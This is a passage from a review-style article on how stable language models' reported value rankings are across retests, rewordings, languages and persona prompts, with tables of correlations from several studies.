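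This explains the mismatch without assuming that models are hypocritical, but it doesn't make the MFQ a good summary of a model's morals. If MFQ scores don't predict how a model judges one-sentence scenes written for the same foundations, researchers can't assume they predict how it judges the longer, messier cases users bring to a chatbot. A fairer test would give both instruments to several dozen models, treat each model as one respondent, and check whether models with higher loyalty scores also judge disloyalty more harshly.

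## Does a model give the same ranking when asked again?

Asking a model again can mean sending the identical prompt a second time, giving the questionnaire after an unrelated conversation, returning to the same service months later, or questioning the model's successor. Each of these lets different things change between the two occasions.

| Repetition | What can change |
|---|---|
| Same prompt again | the random draw of tokens |
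| After an unrelated conversation | the draw and the text in the context window |
| Months later, same service | the draw, the provider's software and hardware, and the model itself if the provider has updated it |
| Successor model | the model |

When psychologists retest students after six weeks, they can see whether the students' priorities have lasted through events such as exams and arguments with friends. By then, the students have forgotten most of their earlier answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats repeated runs of one prompt as the computational counterpart of a retest, but adds that these runs differ because of sampling and technical changes, not mood or fatigue. This difference seems more important than the similarity, because every new run starts from the same text, as if a student filled in the form twice within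 a minute with no memory of the first time.

Asking again after an unrelated conversation is closer to a human retest, because the text in the context window is a model's closest equivalent to a person's recent experiences. A retest after several months resembles a human retest mainly in the length of the wait, since a model doesn't change over time unless the provider changes it. If the provider has replaced the model with a successor, the second test measures a different respondent, even if the two models have nearly the same name.

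### How stable are people's values?

When the Israeli and German students answered again after a few weeks, their scores on Schwartz's values correlated at .62 to .88 with their earlier ones. That is close to the .70 to .90 that *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives as a common benchmark for the reliability of human questionnaires. These correlations measure how far people keep the same order on a single value, which psychologists call rank-order stability. A ranking of one respondent's values depends on ipsative stability, which is whether someone who puts security above hedonism does so both times. Kovač and colleagues took figures for both kinds of stability from two long-term studies.

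| Age at the start | Interval | Rank-order stability | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | .57 | .66 |
| 20 | 8 years | .66 | .59 |

Both groups were at ages when people change a lot, so adults retested after a month would probably do better.

### Sending the same prompt again

Current models give consistent scores when a questionnaire is repeated. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered questionnaires in the roles of 28 respondents, 20 times per role. The intraclass correlation was .93, so about 93% of the variation in scores came from differences between roles and the rest from differences between repeats. The paper compares this with an average of .78 for human retests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports run-to-run correlations of at least .965 on every scale of a questionnaire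 about how models describe themselves. Neither paper's result is specific to values.

These results don't show that models are steadier than people. Contreras points out that memory, mood and context add noise to a human retest but not to separate runs of one prompt. The figures also depend on how much the respondents differ. An intraclass correlation of .93 means that the variance between roles was about 13 times the variance between repeats. If the roles had been so alike that the two variances were equal, the same run-to-run noise would have given a correlation of .50.

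*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) looked at variance instead and reached the opposite conclusion. Across 100 runs each of GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Llama 3.1 8B and ChatGLM3-6B, personality scores varied far more than people's, even for the larger models.

Repeating a prompt more times makes the average more precise, but only for that prompt. *GYROval* cites a calculation by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from .347 to .365. Nearly all the remaining unreliability came from other sources of variation, which repeats can't reduce. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' ten runs per chatbot were repeats of this kind.

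### Why temperature zero doesn't settle the matter

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* that at temperature 0 the correlation between repeats is 1 by construction. This correlation therefore doesn't show how firm an answer is.

Suppose a model gives the answer 5 a probability of 51% and the answer 6 a probability of 49%. At temperature 0 it answers 5 in every run. If a small change in the prompt or the provider's hardware shifts two percentage points from 5 to 6, the model answers 6 in every run, a full point higher. At temperature 1 the same shift would raise the average only from 5.49 to 5.51. *GYROval* cites a related warning from Miller that lowering the temperature may simply turn variation between runs into variation between questions, or bias the result.

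A model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. According to *GYROval*, Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different completions, because the model's server processed the requests in varying batches. A one-digit answer has fewer chances to diverge than a long text, but it could still change if two answers have probabilities of 51% and 49%. Perfect agreement can also result from caching, where a provider returns a stored answer instead of computing a new one. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* advises researchers to take this into account.

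### Asking after an unrelated conversation

Kovač and colleagues varied the topic of a short conversation before each PVQ-40 item. Each of their 21 models talked to a second copy of itself instructed to play a human user. The opening message set the topic: grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. The two copies then exchanged three messages. For each of the ten pairs of topics, the researchers correlated the model's two rankings of the ten values, then averaged the correlations. The table gives some of the results without a persona.

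| Model | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | .84 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits | .82 |
| Qwen-72B | .73 |
| Zephyr-7B | .62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (v0.2) | .48 |
| LLaMa-2-70b-chat | .47 |
| Phi-2 | .30 |
| Qwen-7B | .18 |
| LLaMa-2-70b | .17 |

Every model with instruction or chat training was more stable than the version without it. LLaMa-2-70b's stability was .47 with this training, compared with .17 without it.

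Two rankings of ten values can differ considerably even when their Spearman correlation is .84. Suppose that after a chat about chess, a model's first four values appear in reverse order, and the fifth and sixth, seventh and eighth, and ninth and tenth values swap places. Every value has moved, but the correlation between the two rankings is still .84.

Kovač and colleagues stress that the comparison can show that a model is less stable than people, but not that it is equally stable. The human figures cover years of growing up, while the models' figures cover only a change of topic. LLaMa-2-70b-chat's .47 is lower than both human figures, so its stated ranking was clearly less stable than a person's. Mixtral's .84 is higher than both, but this doesn't show that Mixtral was as stable as a person would be after a conversation about chess.

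The results were worse with personas. The researchers told the models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real-world personas, then checked whether the order of the characters on each value stayed the same when the topic changed. A stable model would, for example, rank Gandalf in the same place on benevolence each time. The highest rank-order stability was .43 for the Tolkien characters and .50 for the real-world personas, both from Mixtral-Instruct. The two versions of GPT-3.5 reached only .20 and .15 on the Tolkien characters. All of these are below the human figures of .57 and .66.

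When the researchers lengthened the conversation from three messages to 43, Mixtral-Instruct's rank-order stability fell from .42 to about .16, but its ipsative stability hardly changed. Each character kept a steady order of values, but the differences between characters became less consistent. A further analysis confirmed that this happened because the characters drifted towards a similar profile.

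The team also let the Tolkien characters give up to ten coins to beggars. For the most stable models, characters with higher benevolence scores gave more, but the correlation stayed below .3. Instability may explain much of this weakness. *From Prompts to Constructs* explains that reliability limits correlation, so a measure with a reliability of .40 can't correlate above √.40, or about .63, with even a perfectly measured outcome. Mixtral-Instruct's stability was .43 for values and .31 for donations. If we treat these as reliabilities, the highest correlation we could expect is √(.43 × .31), or about .37. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because the researchers paired values and donations from the same topic. A correlation just below .3 is therefore weak evidence that these models stated one set of values and acted on another.

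All of these models are now old, but the same researchers have extended the work to newer ones, such as Microsoft's phi-4, in the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*. It uses both the PVQ-40 and the SVS. Instead of using five topics, it simulates the population nine times, each time with a different context for each of the 50 personas. Some of the contexts are Reddit posts of varying length. Because the leaderboard is about role-play, it doesn't update the earlier results for models given no persona.

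Two 2026 studies offer partial evidence on newer models. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in an eating disorder questionnaire. Across 50 separate conversations, the scores of five of the six models had a standard deviation of only 2% to 4% of their mean. Scores were less steady within a single conversation, rising over nine exchanges on neutral subjects for four of five models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. This fits the earlier finding that personas drift during a conversation, though the study measured symptoms rather than values.

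*GYROval* tested 20 models with scenarios that offer two defensible choices, and varied the role, the subject of the scenario, the language and the temperature. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. So a comparison between models may hold even when a single model's score changes. But the benchmark has only two dimensions, so it can't show whether a model's ranking of ten values would stay the same under these changes.

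### Asking months later

In July 2026, Plisiecki and colleagues gave 41 models 58 items that the models had answered in an earlier study. Each model answered each item once, at temperature 1 and in a new context window. Across the models, an item's two sets of answers correlated at .56 on average, and between .39 and .76 for most items. As a baseline, they used items that appeared twice in the original data, whose answers correlated at about .53. They conclude that the months between the studies added essentially nothing to the noise of single answers.

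That conclusion is plausible but less firm than it sounds, because the two averages come from different items. The July questionnaire also contained two exact repeats, which correlated at .82 and .75 within the same run, well above .56. Two items are too few to show that time made a difference, but it may have. The paper gives the interval as about eight months, but it must have been shorter for some models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which did not exist eight months before July 2026.

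The original data come from *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, by largely the same team, which also reports a check on repeated items. Three items appeared twice with identical prompts. Of 139 usable pairs of answers, 70.5% matched exactly, and the correlation was .55. Exact matches are easy to get on a four-point scale if most models choose the same low answer, whereas the correlation reflects only how consistently the models differ from one another. For 35 items that appeared in two different questionnaires, each model's average across the items correlated at .915 between the two.

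Hardly any of these items concern values. The three exact repeats are all about anxiety, and the 35 seem to be mostly about mental imagery and inner speech. The 58 retested items are mainly emotional self-descriptions, though a few are close to Schwartz's values, such as one about always obeying laws and one about wanting power. The original study also included a Schwartz survey and the MFQ-30 but reports no repeats from either. Using a retest correlation of about .55 for a single value item therefore assumes that answers about values are as stable as answers about feelings.

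### From single items to value scores

Value scores average several items, and averaging cancels some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k items that each have reliability r:

r_k = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r).

With r = .55, three items give 1.65/2.10, or about .79, and six give 3.30/3.75, or .88. The formula assumes the items all measure exactly the same thing. Schwartz deliberately chose items that don't, so the last column of the table uses an assumed correlation of only .5 between the stable parts of any two items (what would remain without the noise).

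| Items averaged | Example | Same thing measured | Stable parts correlate at .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | most values in the PVQ-21 | .71 | .65 |
| 3 | each value in the PVQ-RR | .79 | .71 |
| 4 | benevolence in the PVQ-40 | .83 | .75 |
| 6 | universalism in the PVQ-40 | .88 | .81 |

Plisiecki and colleagues' data are consistent with this. The formula predicts .97 for 24 items with a single-item reliability of .56, and their two 24-item scales reached .93 across two studies months apart.

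Both columns also assume independent errors, meaning that the chance error in one answer is unrelated to the chance error in the next. Separate prompts at temperature 1 make the random draws independent, but anything the prompts share can still shift the answers together. If a conversation about chess raises a model's answers to all the achievement items by half a point, the achievement score also rises by half a point, however many items it contains.

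A ranking depends on the differences between value scores, which can be less reliable than the scores themselves. Suppose that two value scores each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .50 across models. The reliability of the difference between them is then (.80 − .50)/(1 − .50), or .60. Scores that look good enough separately can therefore be poor at showing how models differ in the priority they give one value over the other.

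A model's ranking of values can be stable even when retest correlations across models are low. If every model rates benevolence between 5 and 6 and power between 2 and 3, the small differences between models may be mostly noise, and the retest correlation for each value could be near zero. Every model would still rank benevolence above power both times. A retest of a value questionnaire should therefore report how often each pair of values changes order within a model, as well as the correlations across models.

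### Asking a successor

Plisiecki and colleagues publish scores for each model, so readers can compare some versions with their successors. One scale measures how readily a model reports distress, flaws and loss of control, and the other measures how readily it describes a warm and meaningful inner life. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Older and newer version | Distress | Warmth and meaning |
|---|---|---|
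| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | .34, then .33 | .67, then .76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | .09, then .09 | .86, then .75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | .53, then .31 | .82, then .75 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) and K2.6 | .40, then .13 | .77, then .55 |

On both scales, Kimi's scores fell by more than half the range across all 41 models, while Claude Sonnet's distress score hardly changed. An old result may therefore not hold for a newer model in the same family.

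The training that follows pre-training is a likely cause of such jumps. Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 open models before and after this training. The warmth score rose in 62 of them, and the average increase across all 67 was .20. In one Qwen 3.5 model, the distress score fell from .47 to .08. A developer can change this training without changing the pre-trained model, so two versions built on the same pre-trained model may describe themselves quite differently.

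Value rankings may vary less than this between versions. Huang and colleagues found similar PVQ-40 profiles in nearly all their models, so the broad order will probably stay the same through most updates, though the middle of the ranking may change. Researchers can't always check this by retesting older models. By July 2026, nine of the 50 models in the original study were no longer available, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3.

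## How much does the wording of the prompt change the ranking?

Repeating a questionnaire word for word shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the wording. Asking for a model's "view" of a statement instead of its "opinion" doesn't change the question, so it shouldn't change the ranking. Researchers call the effect of such details prompt sensitivity. Two 2024 studies of it reached nearly opposite conclusions.

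### Paraphrase

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places each respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The test measures political attitudes, but researchers give it to models in much the same way as a value questionnaire.

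The researchers wrote ten versions of the sentence that introduces each statement and tried them on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, at temperature 0. GPT-3.5's coordinates were (−1.5, −1.9) when it was asked how it "perceives" the statements and (−3.2, −4.4) when it was told to state its opinion. These positions are further apart than the ones the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did on 14. Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers make claims about how a model answers in a specific application, not about its values in general.

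In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used questions generated by GPT-4. With a few exceptions, they found models relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, different uses and related questions on the same topic. The models' inconsistencies were similar to those of human participants.

Much of this disagreement may come from how the researchers count. Röttger and colleagues count a statement as contradictory if even one of the ten wordings reverses the model's position. If a model had a 95% chance of giving its usual answer to each new wording, about 40% of the statements (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would show a contradiction over ten wordings. The figure for GPT-3.5 was 37%.

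We can also set limits on GPT-3.5's consistency without assuming any such probability. It stayed on one side for 39 statements. For each of the other 23, between five and nine of its ten answers must have been on the more common side, so overall about 81% to 96% of its answers were on the more common side for their statement. Röttger and colleagues add that the instability was concentrated in a subset of statements, so the true figure is probably not at the top of that range. Whether such a model counts as consistent depends on the purpose, since its answers would be a poor guide to its opinion on any single statement but a fair guide to its general leaning.

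Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map with all ten wordings, so their general leaning did not change. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing a 2024 study by Rozado in which models' political biases pointed the same way across different questionnaires. A value ranking would show the same pattern if power stayed near the bottom with every wording while security and conformity changed places.

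### Rewording and misspelling the items

In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (2025), Du, Sun and colleagues altered the PVQ-40 itself. They tested four open models from 2024 with seven to nine billion parameters. They had a larger model write five paraphrases of each item. They also made four misspelled versions, with errors such as swapped letters in one to four words, and three versions with altered answer options. Each model answered every version ten times.

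The table shows the flip rate, the percentage of items on which a model gave more than one answer in ten repeats of the same version.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Misspelled | Altered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 78.5% | 78.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Paraphrases and misspellings hardly changed the averages. Du and colleagues report that more spelling errors made the answers slightly less consistent. Qwen's flip rate did rise, from 47.5% with one error to 62.5% with four, but Llama's fell from 85% to 75%.

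These rates also exaggerate the instability, for the same reason that the count of contradictions in the political test does. If a model gives its usual answer to an item 93% of the time, there is still about an even chance that at least one of ten repeats will differ. Qwen's answers could therefore have been fairly steady from one run to the next.

A more serious limitation of the flip rate is that it compares repeats of one version, so it would miss a model that always answers 5 to the original and 3 to the paraphrase. Du and colleagues therefore also measured how often the answer to an altered version matched the model's most frequent answer to the original. Mistral-7B never changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same, but its answers to altered versions matched only 20.51% of the time, compared with about 17% for choosing at random among six answers. Three students who answered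 both the original and the paraphrased items gave the same answer 95% of the time, so the paraphrases probably kept the meaning.

Mistral's value ranking may have held up despite this result, because the measure counts any change of answer, whatever its size or direction. If a paraphrase made a model answer one point lower on every item, every answer would change but the ranking would stay the same. If the answers changed at random, the ranking would be lost too. Du and colleagues don't report value rankings for the altered versions, so we can't tell whether Mistral's ranking changed.

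### Order and labels of the answers

Replacing the numbers in front of the PVQ answers with letters (or the reverse) raised Llama's flip rate from 77.5% to 95% and Qwen's from 52.5% to 67.5%. This may be because the numbers 1 to 6 indicate which answers are stronger, while letters don't. Changing the order of the answers raised Llama's flip rate to 82.5% but lowered Qwen's to 37.5%.

Du and colleagues found a clearer effect of order when models had to choose between two values, and between two actions, in 1,613 short scenarios. Llama-3-8B tended to pick the second option. When they changed the order of the options, it kept only 52% of its choices of value and 44.6% of its choices of action, about what random choice would produce. When they changed only the labels, it kept about 87%.

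On a rating scale, a preference for one answer position needn't change the ranking. If a model ignores the content of a fixed share of items and picks the first answer, all differences between values shrink by the same proportion. The order changes only if the model does this more often for some values than for others. Suppose a model would rate conformity 4 and hedonism 3 based on content, and the first answer scores 6. If it always considers the content of the conformity items but picks the first answer for half of the hedonism items, hedonism scores 4.5 and overtakes conformity. This could easily happen with portraits that don't fit a chatbot, because the model has less reason to prefer any particular answer.

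The number of answer options also affects stability, but not in the same direction for every model. GLM4-9B changed its answer to every PVQ item at least once, yet it never changed its choice in the two-option scenarios when the prompt stayed the same. When Du and colleagues gave the scenarios six options, GLM4-9B's flip rate rose to more than 56%, while Qwen became more stable.

People aren't perfectly stable either. Huang and colleagues gave their American participants five scenarios a second time with the four options in a different order, and the participants made the same choice 69.4% of the time. A study that treats any change in a model's answer as a failure therefore holds the model to a standard that people don't meet.

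### Choosing an answer or writing one

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass Test to models and found that ten had instructed the model to pick one of the four answers. To see what the instruction changed, they gave ten models the statements and answer options without it. Three of the four GPT models and the open model Zephyr never picked an answer. The model that picked answers most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for 75.8% of the statements.

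The researchers then read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an answer. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. It gave arguments for both sides in 63 and refused to reply at all in only six. Neutrality is a reasonable position on many political statements, but the test can't record it. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model picks a side only when forced to, we shouldn't draw conclusions from which side it picks.

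They also tried increasingly forceful instructions, including one that said the user would lose their job unless the model chose an answer. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt added such threats. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers with any of the instructions. A study's choice of instruction therefore affects which models it can include, as well as the answers they give.

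This objection is weaker for the PVQ, where a model without strong views can choose "a little like me" or "somewhat like me". It may also be weaker for newer models. The commercial models in the 2026 study by Wightman and colleagues gave usable answers to most questions, though the prompt asked for a number.

Du and colleagues compared models' ratings on the PVQ-40 with their free-text answers. They asked each model to express its views in about five sentences, and another model, DeepSeek-R1, classified the text as positive, negative, neutral or without a stance. They counted ratings of 5 and 6 as positive, 3 and 4 as neutral, and 1 and 2 as negative. The rating and the text matched on only 10% of items for GLM4-9B, 17.5% for Mistral-7B, 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 30% for Llama-3-8B.

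The low agreement is partly a result of the design. A rating of 4 ("somewhat like me") counts as neutral, so a model that gives a portrait this rating and then writes approvingly about it counts as inconsistent. The tasks also differ. On a PVQ item, respondents rate how similar they are to the person described, whereas in the writing task they give a view on "this issue". A model can approve of somebody who wants an exciting life without claiming to be like them. The free text was also unstable, and Mistral took the same stance in all ten attempts on only 10% of the items. So the free answers of these small models describe their values no better than the ratings do.

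### Instructions and temperature

Huang and colleagues tested five versions of the instructions and kept the 40 portraits the same. For each model and value, they divided the standard deviation of the scores across the five versions by the mean score. This ratio averaged 9.3%, which is a standard deviation of about 0.42 points for a value with a mean of 4.5.

Some of the 9.3% may come from real differences in what the instructions asked. For example, one version replaces "like me" in the answers with "aligned with my approach".

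How much a standard deviation of 0.42 points affects the ranking depends on whether a new version moves all the values together. If every score rises by half a point, the order stays the same. If each value moves independently, the difference between two values has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.42, or about 0.59. Assuming a normal distribution, two values that are 0.1 points apart on average would then change places in about 43% of versions, two values 0.5 points apart in about 20%, and two values two points apart in fewer than one in a thousand. Even in this unfavourable case, power would almost never overtake universalism, though neighbouring values would often change places.

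The models' choices in everyday dilemmas varied by only 2.5% across versions. But each of those figures comes from thousands of choices, while the PVQ-40 has three to six portraits per value, so averaging may explain part of the difference.

Huang and colleagues also report that temperature made no significant difference, but they tested this only on the dilemmas, with four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Their test statistics were between 1.1 and 5.9, whereas the statistic would average 18 if temperature had no effect and the answers at the three temperatures were independent samples. The samples weren't independent because the models answered the same dilemmas each time, so the test is a poor guide to how much temperature matters. It also doesn't show that temperature has no effect on the PVQ, where it changed GPT-3's ranking.

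### Language

Translation changes a prompt more than paraphrase does, and studies of its effect seem to conflict. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, 100 times each, and found that language had a significant effect on all six foundation scores. Huang and colleagues found almost no effect on Schwartz's values. Each model's English and Chinese profiles were highly correlated, from .954 (Seed 1.6) to .991 (Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2).

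The two studies measured different things. Aksoy tested each foundation separately, so a general rise in all the scores counts as an effect on each foundation, even though it doesn't change their order. GPT-3.5, for example, averaged about 2.8 over the six foundations in Arabic and 4.3 in Russian. With 100 very similar runs in each language, even small differences become statistically significant.

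The top and bottom of the ranking changed much less than the middle. Care came first in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and language, and equality came last in 25. In the middle, for example, GPT-4o-mini ranked purity fifth in English and second in Arabic, but its Arabic scores for purity, authority, proportionality and loyalty all lay between 3.68 and 3.75, so a single changed answer could reorder them.

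We can compare Aksoy's results directly with those of Huang and colleagues by using Aksoy's published averages to calculate the same statistic, the Pearson correlation between a model's English profile and its profile in each other language.

| Language | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | MistralNeMo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | .99 | .91 | .90 | .74 |
| French | .98 | .93 | .92 | .84 |
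| Spanish | .98 | .82 | .97 | .71 |
| Chinese | .96 | .98 | .82 | .69 |
| Japanese | .95 | .88 | .76 | .27 |
| Farsi | .86 | .84 | .65 | .90 |
| Arabic | .86 | .69 | .70 | .61 |

Chinese is the only language besides English that both studies used. The two OpenAI models' results for Chinese are within the range that Huang and colleagues found, so the studies hardly conflict on these models. But the other rows show that a high correlation between English and Chinese doesn't guarantee one between English and Arabic or Farsi.

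The ranking can change even when the correlation between profiles is high. GPT-4o-mini's English and Arabic profiles have a Pearson correlation of .86, but the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only about .49. Care and equality stay in place at the two ends of the ranking and largely determine the Pearson correlation, while all four foundations between them change rank.

Aksoy's comparison may overstate the effect of the questionnaire's language, because the instructions changed too. The items came from official translations, but the instructions were machine translations that native speakers had checked. They told the models not to use words such as "as", "it" and "unfortunately", and a list like that can't work quite the same way in Japanese or Arabic as in English.

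A shift between languages also isn't necessarily an error, because people in different countries answer the MFQ-2 differently and a model might adapt its answers to the speakers of each language. Aksoy compared the models' answers with human answers in six languages and found larger deviations in Arabic and Japanese than in English, so the models didn't adapt successfully in those two languages.

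*One Model, Many Morals* reports a similar pattern for the older MFQ. Care is high in most of its six languages, while the other foundations vary more. However, its figure and description still come from an earlier set of languages, and the paper uses the questionnaire only as a side check on its main experiments.

### What remains unexplained

Most of the conflict disappears when we separate single answers from averaged scores and the ends of a ranking from its middle. The effect of model size is harder to assess because Du and colleagues, who tested only small models, altered the items and counted exact matches, whereas Huang and colleagues, who tested mostly large ones, altered the instructions and correlated averages. Aksoy used the same procedure for every model, and the correlations in the table average .94 for GPT-4o-mini, .86 for GPT-3.5, .82 for MistralNeMo and .68 for Llama 3.1.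 These averages fit the idea that the small open models are less stable, but with only four models from three developers, differences in training could explain them just as well.

Mistral-7B gives identical answers when a prompt is repeated but keeps only a fifth of them after small changes, so it must be responding to something in the wording. Du and colleagues' measures don't show what that is. It is also unclear why GPT-4o-mini's scores are so close together in Arabic and Farsi. The model might have weaker preferences in those languages, or it might have more trouble telling the translated answer options apart.

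Huang and colleagues averaged their results over five versions of the instructions before comparing the two languages, which removes much of the effect of wording. So we can't tell from the high correlations they found how much wording matters for newer models. A better test would be to give current models several paraphrases of the PVQ items themselves and compare the resulting rankings.

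## How far does the ranking depend on the persona?

A persona prompt can be expected to change a model's value ranking in a way that a paraphrase shouldn't, because it tells the model to answer as somebody else. Researchers have collected rankings with four kinds of instruction, which differ in how much they indicate about the values the answers should express.

| Who answers | Typical instruction | Information about values |
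|---|---|---|
| The default assistant | rate how much each person is "like you" | none |
| A demographic persona | answer as somebody of a given age, gender and occupation | indirect |
| A named character | answer as a person with a given surname, or as Gandalf | almost none for a surname, a lot for Gandalf |
| A person with a given value | answer as somebody who cares about obeying all rules | names a priority |

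A sociologist who uses a model to simulate a village wants the priest and the stockbroker to rank tradition differently. A researcher who wants to describe the model itself hopes the ranking stays the same across personas, because a ranking that changes with every role describes the roles rather than the model. Personas that specify values are a poor test of this stability, since a model told to care about rules should rate rules highly. A surname or a hobby is a better test because it gives the model little reason to change its priorities.

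### Five prompts and six models

Rozen and colleagues compared all four kinds of instruction. They had six models from 2023 and 2024 answer the 57-item PVQ-RR 300 times with each of five prompts, at two temperatures. One prompt contained only the questionnaire. The other four also told the model to answer as a person with a random age, gender, occupation and hobby, as a person described in a short biography the model had written earlier, as a person with a given title and surname, or as a person who holds a given value.

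Most of the average rankings correlated above .8 with the human order. The paper names one exception, GPT-4 with the plain prompt, whose correlation was very low. It lists full rankings only for the surname and value prompts, so readers can't see which value GPT-4 ranked first without a persona. The tables contain another exception, Gemini Pro with surnames at temperature 0.7. Its ranking correlates with the human one at only about .49, and caring for close others comes 13th of the 19 values, compared with third at temperature 0. GPT-4's result doesn't seem to hold for later models, since Huang and colleagues found a correlation of .91 between Americans and ten newer models without a persona.

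A model's ranking can correlate above .8 with people's and still differ from it in consistent ways. With the value prompts at temperature 0, GPT-4's ranking correlates with people's at about .82, but it puts protecting nature fourth, compared with 12th for people. All six models rank protecting nature higher than people do, and four of them rank tolerance first, while people rank it sixth. The value prompts can't easily explain these differences. If they name every value about equally often, the boost each value gets from being named roughly cancels out in the average.

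The researchers then tested whether the models' values correlate with one another as people's do. For each model and prompt, they correlated the 19 value scores across the 300 runs and used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a map. They moved and rotated this map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances that remained. This sum, called the misfit, is 0 when the two maps are identical. The table gives the misfits at temperature 0.7.

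| Model | Plain | Demographics | Biography | Surname | Given value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Naming a value in the prompt gave the best fit for most models, but not always by much. At temperature 0, it reduced GPT-4's misfit from 0.92 to 0.23. GPT-4 did as well with biographies at temperature 0.7, and Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details than with a named value.

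### Why naming one value produces the whole circle

The value prompt names only one of the 19 values. To see how it affected the other 18, Rozen and colleagues lined up the answers so that the named value was always at position zero on Schwartz's circle, then averaged them. The named value scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and the values opposite it lowest. A sine curve fitted this pattern well for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

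We can work out why such a curve leads to a circle. Suppose that value i sits at angle θ_i on the circle and has a background score m_i. If the prompt names value k, the model's score for value i is

s_i = m_i + a · cos(θ_i − θ_k),

where a is the strength of the effect. If the named values are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between the scores of values i and j across runs is

r_ij = cos(θ_i − θ_j).

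With 19 values equally spaced around the circle, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and correlate at .95. Values a quarter of the circle apart don't correlate, and opposite values correlate at −1. Random variation in the answers brings these correlations closer to zero but doesn't change the pattern.

The background scores m_i drop out of the correlation, so a model can reproduce the human circle and still have an unusual ranking, or the reverse. The derivation also shows that the circle arises because the researchers named a different value in different runs and the models scored the other values to match. This is impressive, since the researchers didn't specify how a person who obeys all rules feels about excitement. But it draws on knowledge about kinds of people, and a psychology student could fill in the questionnaire in the same way.

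### Does a missing circle mean missing priorities?

Rozen and colleagues conclude that models can't be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. They report that, with the plain prompt, the answers either hardly varied between runs or were inconsistent across items about the same value.

Lack of variation is weak evidence for this conclusion, because a person with firm priorities who answered 300 times in one afternoon would also give nearly the same answers each time. We also shouldn't expect repeated runs of one prompt to form the human circle, because that circle describes differences between people.

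GPT-4's misfit of 0.92 is even less informative because it comes from temperature 0, where the plain runs differed only in whether the questionnaire used male or female pronouns. If the model always gives the same answers to the same text, each value has at most two different scores, one for each version. Any two values then correlate at exactly 1 or −1, unless one of them has the same score in both versions and the correlation can't be calculated.

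Inconsistent answers about the same value would be a better argument, but a later model did well on consistency. Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4o-mini (2024) without naming a value. Over 300 runs, internal consistency (alpha) reached .60 for 16 of the 19 values when all 57 items were in one prompt, and for none when each item had its own prompt. They conclude that a model needs context to reason coherently about values, but answers to separate fixed prompts are independent draws, so alpha would be close to zero for any model tested this way.

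The experiments suggest that the ranking a model reports depends heavily on whom it has been told to be. Even the value prompts, which can make one model report any of 19 sets of priorities, don't establish that models have no single set of their own, because people can also answer in character. With a person, we would check what they do when they aren't playing a role, and the same check for a model requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

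### Moral foundations in 100 roles

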